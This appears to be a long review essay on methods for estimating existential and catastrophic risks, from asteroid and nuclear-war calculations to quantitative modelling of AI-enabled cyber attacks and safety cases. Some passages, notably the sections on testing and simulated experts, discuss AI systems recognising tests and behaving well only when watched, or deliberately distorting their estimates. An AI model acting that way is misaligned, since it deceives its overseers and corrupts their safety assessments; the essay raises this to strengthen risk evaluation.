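The cost per life-year depends heavily on whether an analyst discounts future life-years, because nearly all of the benefit goes to people who do not yet exist. Without discounting, it is far below the tens of thousands of dollars that health services in rich countries commonly pay for a year of life. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, it rises to about $120,000.

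If an analyst ignores future generations completely, the system prevents 5,000 expected deaths among 10 billion people at $4 million each, which is less than American agencies are usually willing to pay to prevent a death. If the United States paid the whole bill and counted only its own 340 million people, the cost would be almost $120 million per death. On these figures, the system can be justified without counting future generations, but only if governments count foreigners' lives or share the cost.

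Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, made a similar calculation for engineered and natural diseases. They assumed that spending $250 billion would cut the risk of extinction by 1 per cent. The cost of saving a life-year ranged from about 12 cents to $1,600, depending on which of three models they used to estimate the risk. Even at $1,600, the spending was over 100 times better value than ordinary biosecurity, so their conclusion holds across this 13,000-fold range. It would not hold if they applied an ordinary discount rate, because it relies on the same vast number of future lives as Matheny's calculation.

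A later objection accepts that those future lives count. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective* discusses work by the economists Alexandrie and Eden, who point out that other measures also affect how many people will live. A child whom a bed net saves from malaria may have children and grandchildren, so bed nets could also have benefits that last as long as humanity does. They argue that, in standard population models, preventing extinction is therefore not uniquely cost-effective. Their argument depends on whether the increase in population lasts. If food or land eventually limits the population, a life saved today makes little difference to its size in 10,000 years, whereas extinction still reduces it to zero.

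### Ten ways to estimate the risk

All these calculations need a probability of extinction. In 2013 Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel compared several ways of estimating one in SRA's journal, using criteria that included effort, transparency and credibility with policymakers. One method, evidential reasoning, lets assessors leave some of the probability unassigned. For example, an assessor might judge that human adaptability gives a 30 per cent probability of surviving the next 1,000 years and a 10 per cent probability of not surviving, and leave the other 60 per cent unassigned. Tonn and Stiefel recommended using several methods and showing all the results to a panel of experts, who would then make an overall judgement.

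Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, collected 67 published estimates that covered 13 kinds of hazard. They doubted the value of Tonn and Stiefel's panel, which they thought would blur the differences between methods and put researchers off by adding work. They rated ten methods on four criteria:

- **Rigour:** how well the method uses the limited evidence.
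- **Uncertainty:** how well it measures and reports what nobody knows.
- **Accessibility:** whether a small research group could use it.
- **Utility:** whether the results are credible and help people choose policies.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely analytical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
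| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighting experts by performance | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured elicitation, such as Delphi | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
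| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

The best-known analytical argument is the doomsday argument. One version is based on the assumption that people today live at a random point in human history, so there is only a 2.5 per cent chance that they live in its last 2.5 per cent. If the past 200,000 years were 97.5 per cent of that history, about 5,100 years would remain, so humanity would have a 97.5 per cent chance of lasting at least that long. Another version gives a 20 per cent chance of extinction within a century. Beard and colleagues think such arguments are useful at most for choosing a prior probability.

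A Bayesian network resembles a fault tree, but each event has a table showing how its probability depends on the events that influence it. Analysts can therefore include shared causes and update the whole network when evidence arrives. But someone has to fill in all the tables, and nobody had yet done so for an existential risk.

The scores are informal judgements, and some are debatable. Fault trees get a low score for uncertainty, but Barrett and colleagues used one to estimate the risk of accidental nuclear war and reported a wide range to reflect the uncertainty. The low score for weighting experts is easier to defend, because none of the seed questions used to set the weights can closely resemble a question about the end of civilisation.

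The warnings from Beard and colleagues are more important than the scores. About 45 per cent of their sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion unsupported by a specific model, data or argument. A simple model can also contain a hidden guess. Two sets of researchers estimated the chance that influenza experiments would start a pandemic by multiplying the probability of a laboratory infection by the probability that it would spread. Their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. Existential risk researchers also kept citing a rate for giant volcanic eruptions that volcanologists often considered too high.

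Beard and colleagues attribute some of this to researchers' concern for their reputations, since admitting uncertainty or setting out their reasoning gives critics more to attack. Specialists worry instead about being publicly tied to an answer. When David Manheim asked experts on infectious disease about a natural disease that could kill a billion people, they at first disputed that it was possible. When he then asked what properties such a disease would need, all but one gave usable answers, but they would not let him quote them by name.

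The main recommendation was to use structured elicitation more often. The 2022 forecasting tournament and the Delphi survey of AI risks have since used it, although better procedures did not lead the tournament's two groups to agree.

### How bad would it have to be?

In the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, Baum replies that most of the estimates Beard and colleagues collected are for something else. They had set the threshold at the collapse of civilisation, but most of their sources estimated only how likely a war or an eruption was. The full calculation is

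P(existential catastrophe) = P(event) × P(severity exceeds the threshold, given the event)

The median estimate for accidental nuclear war was 0.9 per cent a year. If one such war in 100 would end civilisation, the yearly risk of collapse is about 1 in 11,000. If half would, it is about 1 in 220. An analyst could spend years refining the probability of war and still get the risk of collapse wrong by a factor of 50 by misjudging the share of wars that would end civilisation.

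Asteroids show how hard the second term is to estimate. Astronomers can count them and calculate their orbits, so this is probably the best understood global risk. The National Academies' *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) cites an average of 91 deaths a year, about half of them from impacts large enough to cause a global catastrophe. But that figure assumes a size threshold for global catastrophe well below the best estimate of 3 kilometres. The threshold matters because larger asteroids are much rarer. If an asteroid at least 1 kilometre wide hits every 500,000 years on average, and one at least 3 kilometres wide every 5 million, then lowering the threshold from 3 kilometres to 1 makes the estimated risk of a global catastrophe ten times as high.

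Nobody knows where the threshold for global catastrophe is, because it depends on how people would cope with dust, cold and failed harvests. Baum (2018), in *Uncertain Human Consequences in Asteroid Risk Analysis and the Global Catastrophe Threshold*, argues that there may not be one. For the same reason, Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, rejects using humanity's long survival as grounds to dismiss natural hazards. That objection is persuasive for the collapse of civilization, since hunter-gatherers had no power grids or world food trade to lose. It is weaker against using the survival record to limit estimates of extinction risk.

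Baum proposes two cautious size limits for asteroid policy: governments should allow for global environmental effects from asteroids above 100 metres, and for the chance that a military mistakes the explosion of one above 1 metre for a nuclear attack. Asteroid 2024 YR4, at 40 to 90 metres, was below the first limit and far above the second. Metre-sized rocks hit the atmosphere too often for anyone to deflect them all, so the second limit is a reason to improve warning systems.

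Baum's general advice is to act more aggressively when the consequences are uncertain. This helps with one hazard at a time, but not with dividing a government's budget between asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war, because the aftermath of all three is uncertain.

Baum also argues that a number is worth producing only if it could affect a decision. *Value of GCR Information* (Barrett, 2017) offers a way to test this. Suppose a government can afford one of two programmes. Asteroid defence would cut the risk of catastrophe by 2 in a million. Food reserves have an even chance of cutting it by 5 in a million or not at all. Without more research, the government should choose the reserves, for an average cut of 2.5 in a million. If a study could first reveal whether the reserves would work, the government could choose accordingly, and the average cut would rise to 3.5 in a million. If asteroid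 defence were useless, the study would have no value, because the government would choose the reserves whatever the result.

Baum also noticed that the methods that scored best for quality were the hardest to use. In *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), Beard and colleagues accept this trade-off but say researchers could easily improve both quality and ease of use. They have a point, since reporting a range instead of a single figure takes little extra work.

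### The United States government's assessment

In 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires the Department of Homeland Security to coordinate an expert assessment. According to Pielke's *Global Existential Risks* (2024), the Act defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction, and global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could significantly harm or set back civilisation worldwide.

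The department published the first assessment, RAND (2024), in late 2024. It covers AI, asteroids and comets, severe climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. For each, it describes the causes, the uncertainties and how the risk is likely to change over the next decade, and estimates likelihood and consequences "where feasible". RAND counts damage to ecosystems, societies and human capability as well as deaths, which is consistent with Baum's point that the aftermath matters. The assessment concludes that the overall risk has been growing and will probably continue to grow.

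The Act also required the government to plan how to protect civilians in such a catastrophe and to test the plan in an exercise. It requires a new assessment only every ten years. That interval is short enough for supervolcanoes, but AI systems have changed greatly in the two years since the first assessment.

The choice of hazards is partly arbitrary. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026), a survey from the Swedish Global Challenges Foundation, has chapters on climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decisions and asteroids. Unlike RAND, it gives ecological collapse its own chapter, but it has none on supervolcanoes or natural pandemics. Both lists are reasonable, but adding up the risks on either would leave out some hazards.

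### Contested values and narrow scenarios

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made the broader criticism that the most influential work on existential risk rests on a "techno-utopian approach" that few people share. This approach combines the hope that technology will transform human nature, the view that more happy lives make the world better, and the belief that effects on the far future matter most. Under it, a peaceful world that never advanced much beyond today's technology could count as an existential catastrophe, though most people would probably not call it one.

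Cremer and Kemp also objected that researchers tend to study a few dramatic hazards separately and ask whether each could kill everyone. Disaster researchers also look at who is exposed, how vulnerable they are and how they respond. For example, a volcanic eruption that ruins one harvest might cause a few deaths or a worldwide famine, depending on food stocks, export bans and whether countries are at war. Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to use a wider range of methods and the public to be much more involved in deciding which risks to take.

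The criticism of values applies to only some of this work. The American definition of existential risk refers only to extinction, and the asteroid calculation can favour action even when it counts only people alive today. Counting far-future lives matters mainly for the claim that preventing extinction should come before almost everything else.

The criticism of scenarios is harder to answer. Baum and Barrett had already proposed an "integrated assessment" that would put all the risks into one study, and Beard and colleagues describe a global catastrophe as a trigger, a collapse that spreads and a failure to respond. But most published estimates are still for the trigger. Analysts have to start with what they can model, and a model of everything would consist mostly of guesses. This justifies starting with the trigger, but it is also a reason to report the result as the probability of an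 eruption or a war rather than of collapse.

### What each community lacks

Risk analysts use tested methods, can check them against records, and have regulators who must act on their results, but few risk analysts study the worst outcomes. Existential risk researchers do, asking what would follow the collapse of civilisation and whether anyone would recover. However, they do not habitually document their assumptions and uncertainty, as regulators forced the nuclear industry to do. Baum also notes that their work has no built-in audience, since they usually chose the subject because they care about it.

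Borrowing methods only partly solves the problem. Baum's institute has compiled 60 incidents that might have led to nuclear war, from a 1946 crisis over Iranian Azerbaijan to the false missile alert in Hawaii in 2018. The next step would be to score them as the NRC scores reactor precursors, but the NRC calculates its scores from a detailed model of each plant, and nobody has an equally good model of a government in a crisis. The Hawaii alert could have led to war only if someone with the authority to launch had believed it and acted within 38 minutes, before the correction went out, and nothing suggests that this came close to happening. For more serious incidents, historians disagree about how close the world came to nuclear war.

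To find an audience, Baum looks for measures that decision-makers already want for other reasons. For example, a city that stores food for hurricanes is also slightly better prepared for a volcanic winter. This approach is sensible and needs no estimate of the probability of collapse, but it fails when reducing one danger may increase another, as with nuclear disarmament. To judge whether such a measure is worthwhile, a government needs estimates of both dangers.

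## Applying the methods to AI

In 2017, Barrett and Baum drew what was probably the first fault tree for an AI catastrophe, having already used one to study accidental nuclear war. Their paper, *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis*, deals with an AI system that becomes far more intelligent than people by repeatedly improving itself. The tree works backward from the catastrophe to features of the system and decisions by the people who develop and manage it. Barrett and Baum based its structure on earlier writing on the subject and left the probabilities for later work.

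No such system existed, so nobody could test the tree's parts. Eight years later, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) still found that people mostly described the danger of extinction from AI in vague terms, with few step-by-step accounts of how it could happen. Most newer risk models start with existing AI systems and a kind of harm that already has a record, such as cyber attacks.

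### A six-step method

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, adapt methods from nuclear power and other industries. (This is Steve Barrett of the research organisation SaferAI, not the Tony Barrett of the nuclear war model.) They want to estimate uplift, the increase in an attacker's success, reach or frequency that comes from using an AI system. For cyber attacks, their method works like this:

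1. Choose the scenarios. Each one combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Standard lists of these give 560 combinations, so the analysts drop the implausible ones and keep a few that represent the rest.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does.
3. Estimate each of these without AI, using incident reports, case studies and an expert reviewer.
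4. Choose an indicator of what AI systems can do. This is usually a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, which the analysts rank from easy to hard.
5. Ask experts how each estimate would change if the attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given level of difficulty.
6. Have a computer draw values from the experts' ranges many times and combine them, which gives a range for the total loss.

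The fifth step uses the IDEA procedure for expert panels. A typical question is how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain kind of malware if it had full use of such a system.

To check the third step, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it was one person's review of one risk model, and it shows only that an expert can spot clearly wrong figures.

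### A worked example

Suppose criminals launch 40 ransomware attacks a year on a country's hospitals, locking up their files and demanding payment. Five per cent of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $5 million. The expected loss is

40 × 0.05 × $5 million = $10 million a year

Experts then judge that an AI system would let the criminals launch 60 attacks a year and succeed in 10 per cent of them:

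60 × 0.10 × $5 million = $30 million a year

The uplift triples the loss. The extra attacks multiply it by 1.5 and the higher success rate multiplies it by 2.

| Input | Without AI | With AI | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks a year | 40 | 60 | Incident reports for the first, experts' judgement for the second |
| Chance of success | 5% | 10% | Case studies and a reviewer's judgement for the first, experts' judgement for the second |
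| Loss per success | $5 million | $5 million | Reported losses, and experts' judgement that AI would not change them |

The analysts can measure the AI system's benchmark score directly, but the score appears in neither calculation. Experts have to judge what it means for real attacks. Even the figures for attacks without AI are partly guesswork, because criminals rarely publicise their failures and victims sometimes keep quiet about attacks.

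### Results for cyber attacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack, from phishing emails by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The researchers invited 43 security experts, and nine took part. The risk model for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms needed about 50 estimates from each expert, so the panel covered only that model. For the other eight, the researchers had an AI system, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five experts with different invented backgrounds. One human expert then looked through its answers for implausible figures.

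The estimated risk was higher with the best AI systems of October 2025 than without AI for seven of the nine kinds of attack. The estimated risk from amateur phishing rose the most, because AI could already help research victims and write personalised emails. No single input explained the increases, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause.

The estimated risk fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. One reason given in the simulated experts' responses was that AI tools might hinder highly skilled attackers. But at least part of the fall comes from the method, because the simulated experts also tended to replace a wide, lopsided range with a narrow, symmetrical one, which can lower the average even if the attacks haven't changed.

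Murray and colleagues could compare real and simulated experts only for ransomware attacks on smaller firms. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the real experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. These gaps compound because the method multiplies its inputs. If three inputs are each 70 per cent too low, their product is about 37 times too low. The real experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was much larger than the simulated experts', in some cases more than ten times as large.

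Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. The real experts also disagreed widely, and one expert's figure for attacks with AI was only a third of the figure for attacks without it, apparently because the expert overlooked the baseline. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but think the results can help set priorities. Using them to set priorities still needs some caution, because for eight of the nine attacks the results mostly reflect a single AI system's estimates.

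The estimates also leave out two things that would lower the risk. Defenders may respond to AI-assisted attacks with better defences, and developers' safeguards may stop some criminals from using an AI system. Murray and colleagues left out the safeguards because determined users could still get around them.

### Other risk models

Analysts who choose a few scenarios to keep the work manageable may choose the wrong ones. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues offer a more systematic search in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). As Jackson, Raman and colleagues describe it in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), assessors go through an AI system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools it can use and the parts of society it could affect. For each, they ask what harm could follow if the system performed well and if it performed badly. A system that writes software,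 for example, could produce effective malware for a criminal or leave a security hole in a bank's website. The assessors trace each hazard forward to its possible harms and trace harms back to their causes.

They then rate likelihood and severity in broad bands and collect the results in a report card. For misuse, the likelihood is

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse)

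Murray and colleagues worry that the search could produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. The broad bands reflect how little anyone knows, but they have the same weakness as other risk matrices. If every band covers a factor of ten, two risks in the same cell can differ almost a hundredfold.

In another paper from 2026, Jackson, Raman and others propose a Bayesian network to estimate the probability that an AI-enabled cyber threat crosses a set limit. Crossing it could trigger an audit or a pause in releasing the AI system. The network includes defences as well as attackers' abilities, so analysts can use it to estimate how much a better defence would reduce the risk. But an event with ten yes-or-no influences needs a table of 1,024 probabilities. A standard network also cannot contain loops, such as attackers and defenders repeatedly adapting to each other.

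Analysts have to think of a harm before they can apply any of these methods to it. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. They want to move as many as possible from the third group to the second. In their method, one team writes a detailed story of an AI catastrophe, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates its probability and the losses it would cause. An agency combines and publishes the results, and the first team then writes another story.

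They take as their model an exercise that American insurers already carry out. The government's terrorism insurance programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium across part of Atlanta, and specified the street corner, wind speed and amount of explosive. No such attack has happened, but insurers can estimate the losses because they know which buildings and workers they cover there.

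That exercise is a precedent for only half of the proposal, because it mainly covers the losses from an attack rather than its probability. A detailed story also makes the probability harder to interpret. A bomb on that corner at 11 o'clock on a particular Tuesday is extremely unlikely, so the underwriters would have to estimate the probability of all roughly similar attacks, and they might disagree about which ones count. The stories are probably more valuable than the probabilities, since a company can prepare for a disaster once someone has described it.

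### What does not carry over from reactors

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that most standards for managing AI risks predate general-purpose systems. It distinguishes problems that scientists have not solved from cases where AI developers depart from established practice or fail to apply it. More research would mainly help with the unsolved problems, several of which arise when analysts try to assess the risk of an AI system as they would that of a nuclear reactor.

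**Analysts cannot list all the ways a general-purpose AI system could fail.** The *Reactor Safety Study* could start from one source of danger, melted fuel, and work backward to its causes. A general-purpose AI system has no such single source. The 22 experts at a workshop held by Jackson and colleagues thought that many current risk estimates are in effect lower bounds because they cover only some scenarios. New kinds of attack are also hard to estimate. Amateur hackers do not attack uranium-processing plants today, but AI might make it possible. Multiplying today's number of attacks, zero, by any uplift from AI still gives zero, so an analyst would have to guess the future number outright.

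**The system and its surroundings change quickly.** The best AI system in the cyber study could complete 55 per cent of the tasks on Cybench, one of the study's two benchmarks. Newer systems score much higher, and once a system can solve every task, the benchmark cannot measure further progress. As AI becomes part of ordinary criminal work, analysts will also have fewer attacks without AI to use as a baseline. The workshop's participants generally wanted analysts to update a risk model when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI system, and not only on fixed dates.

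**The inputs rise and fall together.** An AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, partly because someone would otherwise have to estimate how each pair is related, and ten inputs form 45 pairs. In the hospital example, suppose the experts are unsure whether AI will lead to 40 or 80 attacks a year, and whether 5 or 15 per cent of them will succeed, with each value equally likely. If the inputs are independent, the expected loss is $30 million, with a one-in-four chance of the worst case, a loss of $60 million. If both depend on how capable the AI system turns out to be, so that they are either both high or both low, the expected loss rises to $35 million and the chance of the worst case rises to one in two. Backup pumps have a similar problem when a common cause makes them fail together.

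**AI systems may recognise tests.** Unlike a pump, an AI system may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Suppose a system does something dangerous in 1 per cent of real tasks, but recognises nine out of ten tests and always behaves well in those. A thousand tests will then reveal about one dangerous act instead of ten, making the estimated risk ten times too low. Running a million tests would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about ten times too low. Testers would have to make the tests harder to distinguish from real use, or find evidence that does not depend on the system's behaviour in tests.

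Analysts who use one AI system as a simulated expert to estimate the danger of another may get answers skewed by blind spots the two systems share. A capable enough system may also deliberately distort its answers.

Analysts also have few outcomes to check their results against. No AI catastrophe has happened, and near misses are poorly documented. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a risk model separately. For example, researchers can give some novice hackers access to an AI system, withhold it from others and compare how many in each group complete a task. If 10 per cent succeed with AI and 5 per cent without it, the result supports the doubled success rate in the hospital example. The test would not show how many criminals would try, or how a real hospital would respond.

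### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

The companies that develop the most advanced AI systems mostly rely on capability thresholds. They test whether a system can do something dangerous, such as give substantial help with making a biological weapon, and add safeguards planned in advance if it can. A risk threshold instead limits the probability and size of the harm. Murray and colleagues cite an American aviation rule, under which failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying.

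Suppose a government limits the expected loss from the hospital attacks to $20 million a year. The AI system in the example exceeds that limit, with an expected loss of $30 million. If the hospitals then improve their defences and cut the attacks' success rate from 10 to 6 per cent, the expected loss falls to $18 million, which is within the limit. A capability threshold would not reflect this improvement, because the AI system's capabilities have not changed.

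Capability thresholds are much easier to apply than risk models, because a company can test its own system but cannot find out how many criminals there are or how well each hospital protects itself. It makes sense to use a capability threshold to decide when to look more closely, and a risk model to judge whether the safeguards are enough.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already calls on developers of the most advanced systems to model how certain risks could lead to harm. It covers cyber attacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Chin notes that the Code's definition of risk modelling puts little emphasis on numbers. The Code also calls for risk estimation and for "state of the art" methods, but it does not specify those methods, and according to Jackson and colleagues, experts have not agreed on what they are.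 Two companies could therefore use very different methods and both say they comply.

California's law on advanced AI, Senate Bill 53, requires developers to assess catastrophic risks and publish the results. Jackson and colleagues summarise its definition of a catastrophic risk as one that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Britain's criterion for industrial sites also starts at 50 deaths but adds a frequency, once in 5,000 years. The Californian definition sets no frequency, so developers can use it to identify which risks to examine but not to decide how much risk is too much.

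### Outside assessors

A company that assesses its own AI system has a financial interest in the result. At Jackson and colleagues' workshop, some participants wanted developers to produce at least the basic risk models and wanted outside evaluators to check, challenge or extend them with independent information.

This division of work makes sense. In the hospital example, the developer would know best what its AI system can do, but hospitals and the police would know more about the attacks. An evaluator with access to both kinds of information could judge whether 60 attacks a year was a plausible estimate.

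The participants also considered a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which brings together the results of independently developed climate models. But the panel works by consensus, which has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates of risk. AI developers would have commercial reasons to press for low estimates too.

The participants thought that no organisation should sell services to a developer and later audit it. They wanted legal protection for companies that disclose a danger in good faith before fixing it. They also wanted only trusted technical bodies to see details that could help an attacker. They pointed to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs because airlines hesitated to report problems directly to their regulator.

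### Comparing AI with nuclear power

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has argued that society demands far lower risks from nuclear power stations than AI developers say they are taking. The figures from earlier sections allow a rough test of this comparison.

In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the typical expert gave a 3 per cent probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the typical superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. Spread evenly over 78 years, these come to about 1 in 2,600 and 1 in 20,500 a year. American regulators proposed a guideline of 1 in a million a year for a large release of radioactive material from each reactor. The experts' annual figure is about 390 times that guideline, and the superforecasters' is about 50 times.

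This comparison is between one reactor and all the AI systems in the world. A hundred reactors that each just met the guideline would together have a yearly risk of about 1 in 10,000. The experts' figure for AI is about four times that combined risk, and the superforecasters' figure is half of that risk. But a large release might kill thousands of people, while extinction would kill more than eight billion. Any limit that accounted for the number of deaths would have to be far stricter for AI, so Russell's conclusion still holds.

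Russell's comparison is more persuasive as an argument about who has to provide the evidence than as a comparison of numbers. Analysts derive a reactor's risk from a model whose parts they can check, but the figures for AI are opinions about an event with no precedent, so analysts cannot use them to calculate how many times too dangerous AI is. The argument about evidence is stronger because the owner of a reactor must show regulators that it is safe enough to run, whereas no AI developer could currently show that its system met a target of one in a million a year, even if the system were that safe.

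### Should these numbers guide policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can derive a probability from similar past events, a theory of how the event would come about, or personal judgement. Human extinction from AI has no similar past events and no tested theory, so forecasters have to rely on judgement. Their records on ordinary questions are not evidence that their judgement about extinction is reliable, and stating a guess as a precise figure can make it look like a finding.

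Murray and colleagues defend numerical risk estimates because people can prove them wrong. If a model predicts that AI will increase the damage from cyber attacks tenfold and yearly losses do not change, the model is wrong somewhere. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute. Publishing numbers also helps experts find where they disagree. Two experts who both call a risk serious may find that they agree about the chance that an attack succeeds and differ only about the number of attackers, which someone could then investigate.

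The two sides are largely talking about different numbers. Cyber attacks happen every day, so researchers can see where a risk model for them fails and improve it. They can't test a probability of extinction by 2100 in this way before it is too late to matter, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right about that. Their case is weaker if a government has to choose between safeguards, because it then has to judge which dangers are larger, whether or not it writes down a figure.

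Analysts can also use risk models for less demanding tasks, such as ranking safeguards. Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models with different assumptions and comparing the results. If the models disagree about the total loss but all rank one safeguard above another, a government can reasonably choose the higher-ranked one. Applying a risk threshold requires stronger evidence, because a lower bound on a risk cannot show that the risk is below the threshold. I would therefore use current risk models to help decide where to spend money on defence, but not to certify that an AI system is safe.

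### Safety cases

A developer can present its evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. British nuclear regulation formally introduced the idea in 1965, and it later spread to other industries. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

A safety case and a risk model can support each other. The safety case might claim that the developer has identified the main hazards and estimated their size, with the risk model as evidence. But when a safety case depends on many claims, each one must be very likely to be true. If it depends on ten independent claims, each 99 per cent likely to be true, there is almost a 10 per cent chance that at least one is false. That chance of error may be acceptable for a system that could do limited harm, but it is far too high to support a claim that the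 risk of a catastrophe is one in a million.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object to how AI researchers have adopted the safety case. In other industries, engineers begin a safety case when they start designing a system and keep it up to date until they retire the system. Many of the proposals for AI concentrate on the decision to release a finished system, and base the case for its safety on tests that found nothing dangerous. The paper compares this with aircraft, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout their design, not simply because test flights did not crash.

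Their criticism is especially important if AI systems can recognise tests, because an argument that rests on tests alone is then much weaker. Evidence about how a developer chose the training data, or why it rejected a riskier design, does not depend on how the finished system behaves under observation. They also warn of "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company had already decided. An outside auditor could help prevent this, provided the auditor sees the evidence as well as the argument.

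### The Society for Risk Analysis and AI

SRA's journal has published a two-volume special issue, *Artificial Intelligence for Risk Analysis and the Risks of AI*. Bier, Borgonovo and colleagues (2025) introduced the first volume in April 2025, and Bier and colleagues (2026) introduced the second in March 2026. Tony Cox, the critic of risk matrices, is one of the four editors.

Bier and colleagues describe 14 papers in their editorial for the first volume. Many are about using AI to study other risks. In one, researchers used near misses recorded by the US Coast Guard to predict accidents at sea. Others examine the risks of particular AI systems, including those in hospitals and ten robots that look after coats in a public cloakroom. Only one paper, by Baum, deals with a catastrophe for all of humanity. Baum compares the capabilities of existing language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots,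 with those an AI system would need to take control of key decisions. Analysts will have to repeat that comparison as the models improve.

Collier, Gruss and Abrahams asked ChatGPT and other language models to help assess product safety, including by listing ways a product could fail. Safety experts judged the answers inconsistent, generic and sometimes unrealistic, but useful for first ideas. Newer systems may well do better, but an analyst who uses them as simulated experts should test them on the task before relying on their estimates.

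The Society for Risk Analysis held six sessions on AI at its 2025 meeting. Robert Horton of Dallas-Fort Worth International Airport gave a keynote talk on how airports can use AI to improve safety and anticipate disruption, but neither of the two keynote sessions was about the dangers of AI. Most of the detailed models of AI risk come from organisations that specialise in AI policy, such as SaferAI, although Murray and colleagues cite Kaplan and Garrick's 1981 paper.
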